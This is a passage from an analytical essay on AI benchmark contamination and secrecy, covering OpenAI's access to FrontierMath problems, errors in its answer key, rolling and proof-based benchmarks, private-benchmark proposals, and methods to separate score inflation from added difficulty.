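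In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25% on FrontierMath, while earlier models had scored less than 2%. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had funded the benchmark and that Epoch AI had not disclosed this until the day of the announcement. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about the funding. Epoch AI acknowledged in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI owned the 300 problems it had commissioned and could see the solutions to all but a planned holdout set of 50.

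According to a discussion under *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch AI said it had a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on the FrontierMath material. One reader urged Epoch AI to get the agreement in writing. Even a written agreement not to train on the problems would not rule out adaptive overfitting, because a developer could still use them to choose between versions of a model.

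The held-out problems provide a partial check. The table shows OpenAI's access to the problems alongside the results for one of its models, as given in Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*.

| | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Problems in the set | 290 | 48 |
| Problems OpenAI could see | 290 | 28 |
| Solutions OpenAI could see | 237 | 28 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, solutions available to OpenAI | 52% | 25% |
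| GPT-5.4 Pro, solutions held out | 42% | 55% |

If OpenAI had trained on the solutions, GPT-5.4 Pro would probably have done worse on the held-out problems. It did in Tiers 1–3 but not in Tier 4, and neither difference was statistically significant. An earlier model, GPT-5 Pro, showed no sign of an advantage on the problems that weren't held out. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that five of the eight problems the model solved were held out, although held-out problems made up only 20 of the 48.

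These comparisons make very large inflation unlikely but cannot detect a moderate amount. With 53 held-out solutions in Tiers 1–3, the 10-point difference has a margin of error of about 15 points. OpenAI also had the text of those 53 problems, so it could in principle have worked out the solutions. Epoch AI withheld whole problems only in Tier 4.

Keeping a problem hidden also doesn't stop a model from finding published mathematics that makes it easier. GPT-5.4 Pro solved one FrontierMath Tier 4 problem apparently by finding a 2011 paper, unknown to the problem's author, that let it skip much of the intended work. FrontierMath's rules allow models to look up papers, so the solution was legitimate.

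### Errors behind closed doors

In May 2026 Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After people checked the results, the figure rose to 42%. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* records that the group corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338.

The errors affected 128 of the original 300 problems in Tiers 1–3. If correct solutions to the faulty problems never matched the official answers, a model that solved every problem correctly would have scored about 57%. GPT-5.4 Pro's overall score of 50% would then mean that it had solved most of the sound problems. This estimate is rough, because some faulty problems may still have been passable. The errors also make the comparison between held-out and other problems less reliable, since they may have been more common in one group.

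Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that all scores rose after the corrections, while the ranking of models stayed similar. Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4. The old scores therefore ranked the models reasonably well but badly understated their abilities.

The errors lasted about a year and a half after the benchmark's announcement, and might have been found sooner if more people had seen the problems. SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro also had many faulty items, but anyone could compare their tests with the task descriptions. Wrong answers in a secret key can still help detect leaks. A model that hasn't seen the key would rarely give the same wrong answer, so frequent matches would be strong evidence of a leak.

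When published scores disagree, hidden problems also make it hard for outsiders to check which is right, because they cannot repeat the test themselves. TNW reports that OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra first gave a rival model, Claude Fable 5.1, a FrontierMath score of 87.8%, then changed it to 78% and later to 83%. OpenAI said that most evaluations vary by a few points with the model version, the harness and the run.

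### Questions newer than the model

Rolling tests avoid some of these problems by using questions that did not exist when a model was trained. LiveCodeBench collects programming contest problems with their publication dates, so an evaluator can compare a model's scores on problems from before and after its training data end. LiveBench, another rolling test, covers a wider range of tasks. Both can publish old questions for outsiders to check.

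Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, cite a test in which GPT-4 solved ten out of ten older problems from Codeforces, a programming-contest site, and none of ten recent ones. If the age of a problem made no difference, the chance that all ten successes would be on older problems would be about 1 in 185,000.

Chance is therefore not a plausible explanation, but the cause could be either memorisation or harder recent problems, even though the researcher who ran the test chose from the easiest category in both periods. A better test would use several models with different training cut-offs. Each model's score should fall at its own cut-off if memorisation is the cause, whereas all the scores should fall at the same date if the contests became harder.

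This method depends on knowing when a model's training data end. Developers may add newer material in later stages of training, and outsiders usually have to rely on the date the developer announces. A new contest can also reuse an old idea, so a recent publication date does not guarantee that a problem is new.

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) takes the idea further with a benchmark of 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved in August 2026. Models have to submit proofs that a computer can check, so there is no answer key to leak or get wrong. In the first official run, GPT-6 Astra solved two problems and four other models solved none.

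Later models may learn published solutions in training, so Epoch AI plans to remove problems solved before a model's training cut-off and compare all models on those that remain. That may soon leave few problems. *FrontierMath Erdős* reports that OpenAI released over 700 proofs in October 2026, which solved many of the benchmark's 68 problems at once. The remaining problems will also tend to be harder, so a later model's raw score on them would not be comparable with an earlier model's score on the full set.

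The other drawbacks differ from those of a secret test. A full run costs roughly $20,000, and a model has to translate its argument into a formal proof, which can take far more work than finding the argument. AI also wrote the formal statements for 18 of the problems, and Epoch AI is still seeking expert review of them.

### Publishing the design and hiding the questions

As a compromise, Truong and colleagues recommend keeping a benchmark's content private and publishing its design. The content includes the questions, answers and scoring rules, and the design covers what the benchmark is meant to measure and the evidence that it does so. They base their argument on economic theory and five case studies, and report no new measurements of how well this approach works.

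One case is the SAT, the American university admissions test. Its organisers keep current questions secret but publish detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades. Truong and colleagues recognise that keeping questions secret is harder for AI evaluators. A student leaves the exam with an imperfect memory of the questions, while a company that runs its own model receives the full text of every question and can store it.

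The US standards institute NIST prevents this in its tests of face-recognition software. Companies submit their algorithms, and NIST runs them on secret images, which often stay secret even after the test ends. This is probably the strongest protection in the five cases. Using it for a leading language model would require the developer to let the evaluator run the model on the evaluator's own computers, and companies guard their best models closely.

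Secrecy also gives the holder of a test a lot of power. Scale AI, which commissioned GSM1k, runs private leaderboards called SEAL and also sells training data to AI developers. Truong and colleagues warn that its clients could receive training material that resembles its tests. This might raise a client's score even if no question had leaked, and outsiders could not compare the training material with the tests to find out. ARC Prize tries to reduce such suspicions by disclosing its donors and giving them no access to private puzzles. An academic panel reviews its policy but does not check every result.

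The proposal is less convincing where Truong and colleagues count the formula that turns Chatbot Arena votes into scores as content that developers can exploit. Hiding the formula would make the ranking harder to check, and it would not have stopped Meta's private tests of Llama 4 variants.

Experience with ARC-AGI also suggests that keeping questions private is not enough if developers can use the published design to produce millions of similar ones. The foundation responded by publishing the format and scoring rules of ARC-AGI-3 while making the private games differ from the public examples. This makes preparation harder, but it also prevents anyone from using the public games to predict a model's private score.

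### The cost of replacement

Evaluators can keep replacing tests as models catch up, but each new test tends to take more work to create and stay useful for less time. Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026) describe this pattern in mathematics in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*. Models took about three years to pass 90% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Later benchmarks moved to competition problems and then to FrontierMath, where a single problem can take an expert days to solve. People may eventually be unable to write harder questions or check the answers.

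ARC-AGI-3 stayed difficult for an even shorter time. The foundation set up a game studio to build it and tested the games on about 500 people, paying them $115 per 90-minute session. About six months after the launch, a model using one harness got an almost perfect score.

Marro and colleagues propose having models write the questions and criticise one another's answers. A question enters the test only if the answer given by the model that wrote it survives criticism from all the other models. When another model answers the question, the model that wrote it must accept the answer or identify a specific error, for example by giving a counterexample. Other models judge the dispute, and people decide when those judges disagree. Judging a specific claimed error is much less work than checking a whole solution.

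In a trial of eight models on mathematics, the rankings were stable and agreed fairly well with existing benchmarks. The method needs no fixed set of secret questions, so there is less to leak. But an answer counts as correct if no critic finds a mistake, and models may share blind spots, as reward models in an ensemble often do.

### Telling a harder test from lost inflation

When a model scores lower on a replacement test, the new questions may be harder, the old score may have been inflated, or both may be true. An evaluator can separate the two effects by including some of the same secret questions in both tests.

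Suppose an evaluator writes 2,000 questions, publishes 1,500 chosen at random and keeps the other 500 secret. The two groups should then be about equally hard. A year later, the evaluator replaces the public questions with 1,500 new ones and keeps the secret 500 in the test. A model gets these results:

| Old public questions | Secret questions in both versions | New questions |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 84% | 75% |

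The overall drop from old public questions to new ones is 15 points. It divides into

lost inflation = 90 − 84 = 6 points

extra difficulty = 84 − 75 = 9 points.

For this model, 75% on the new questions is therefore equivalent to about 84% on the old scale. The margin of error on the six-point estimate is about 3.5 points either way. With only 50 secret questions, the margin would be about 10 points, too wide to show whether there had been any inflation.

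This works only if the shared questions are secret. If they had come from the public part of the old test, the model's preparation would have raised its score on them to about 90% as well, and the evaluator would have attributed the whole 15-point drop to harder questions. Each use also exposes the secret questions a little more, so the evaluator needs to replace some every time.

An evaluator without secret questions can use test-takers who have not prepared for the old test as a comparison group. Koretz and colleagues gave pupils in one district a new mathematics test that covered the same content as the district's current exam but included open-ended questions. Because the new format might be harder for everyone, they first gave both tests to pupils in two other districts that did not rely on that exam, and used the results to put the scores on the same scale. On that scale, pupils in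 the original district still scored seven months lower on the new test, which the difference in format could not easily explain.

For AI models, the equivalent is to run both tests on models trained before the old test was published. If these older models score nine points lower on the new test and a recent model of similar ability scores 15 points lower, the recent model's score on the old test was probably inflated by about six points. The models must be similar in ability because weak models usually lose more points than strong ones when questions get harder, as happened with the remade image tests.

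Of FrontierMath's original 350 problems, 203 needed no correction, so they could be used to link the benchmark's two versions. If Epoch AI recalculated old and new models' scores on those problems alone, readers could see how much of the recent rise in scores came from better models and how much from corrections to the benchmark.
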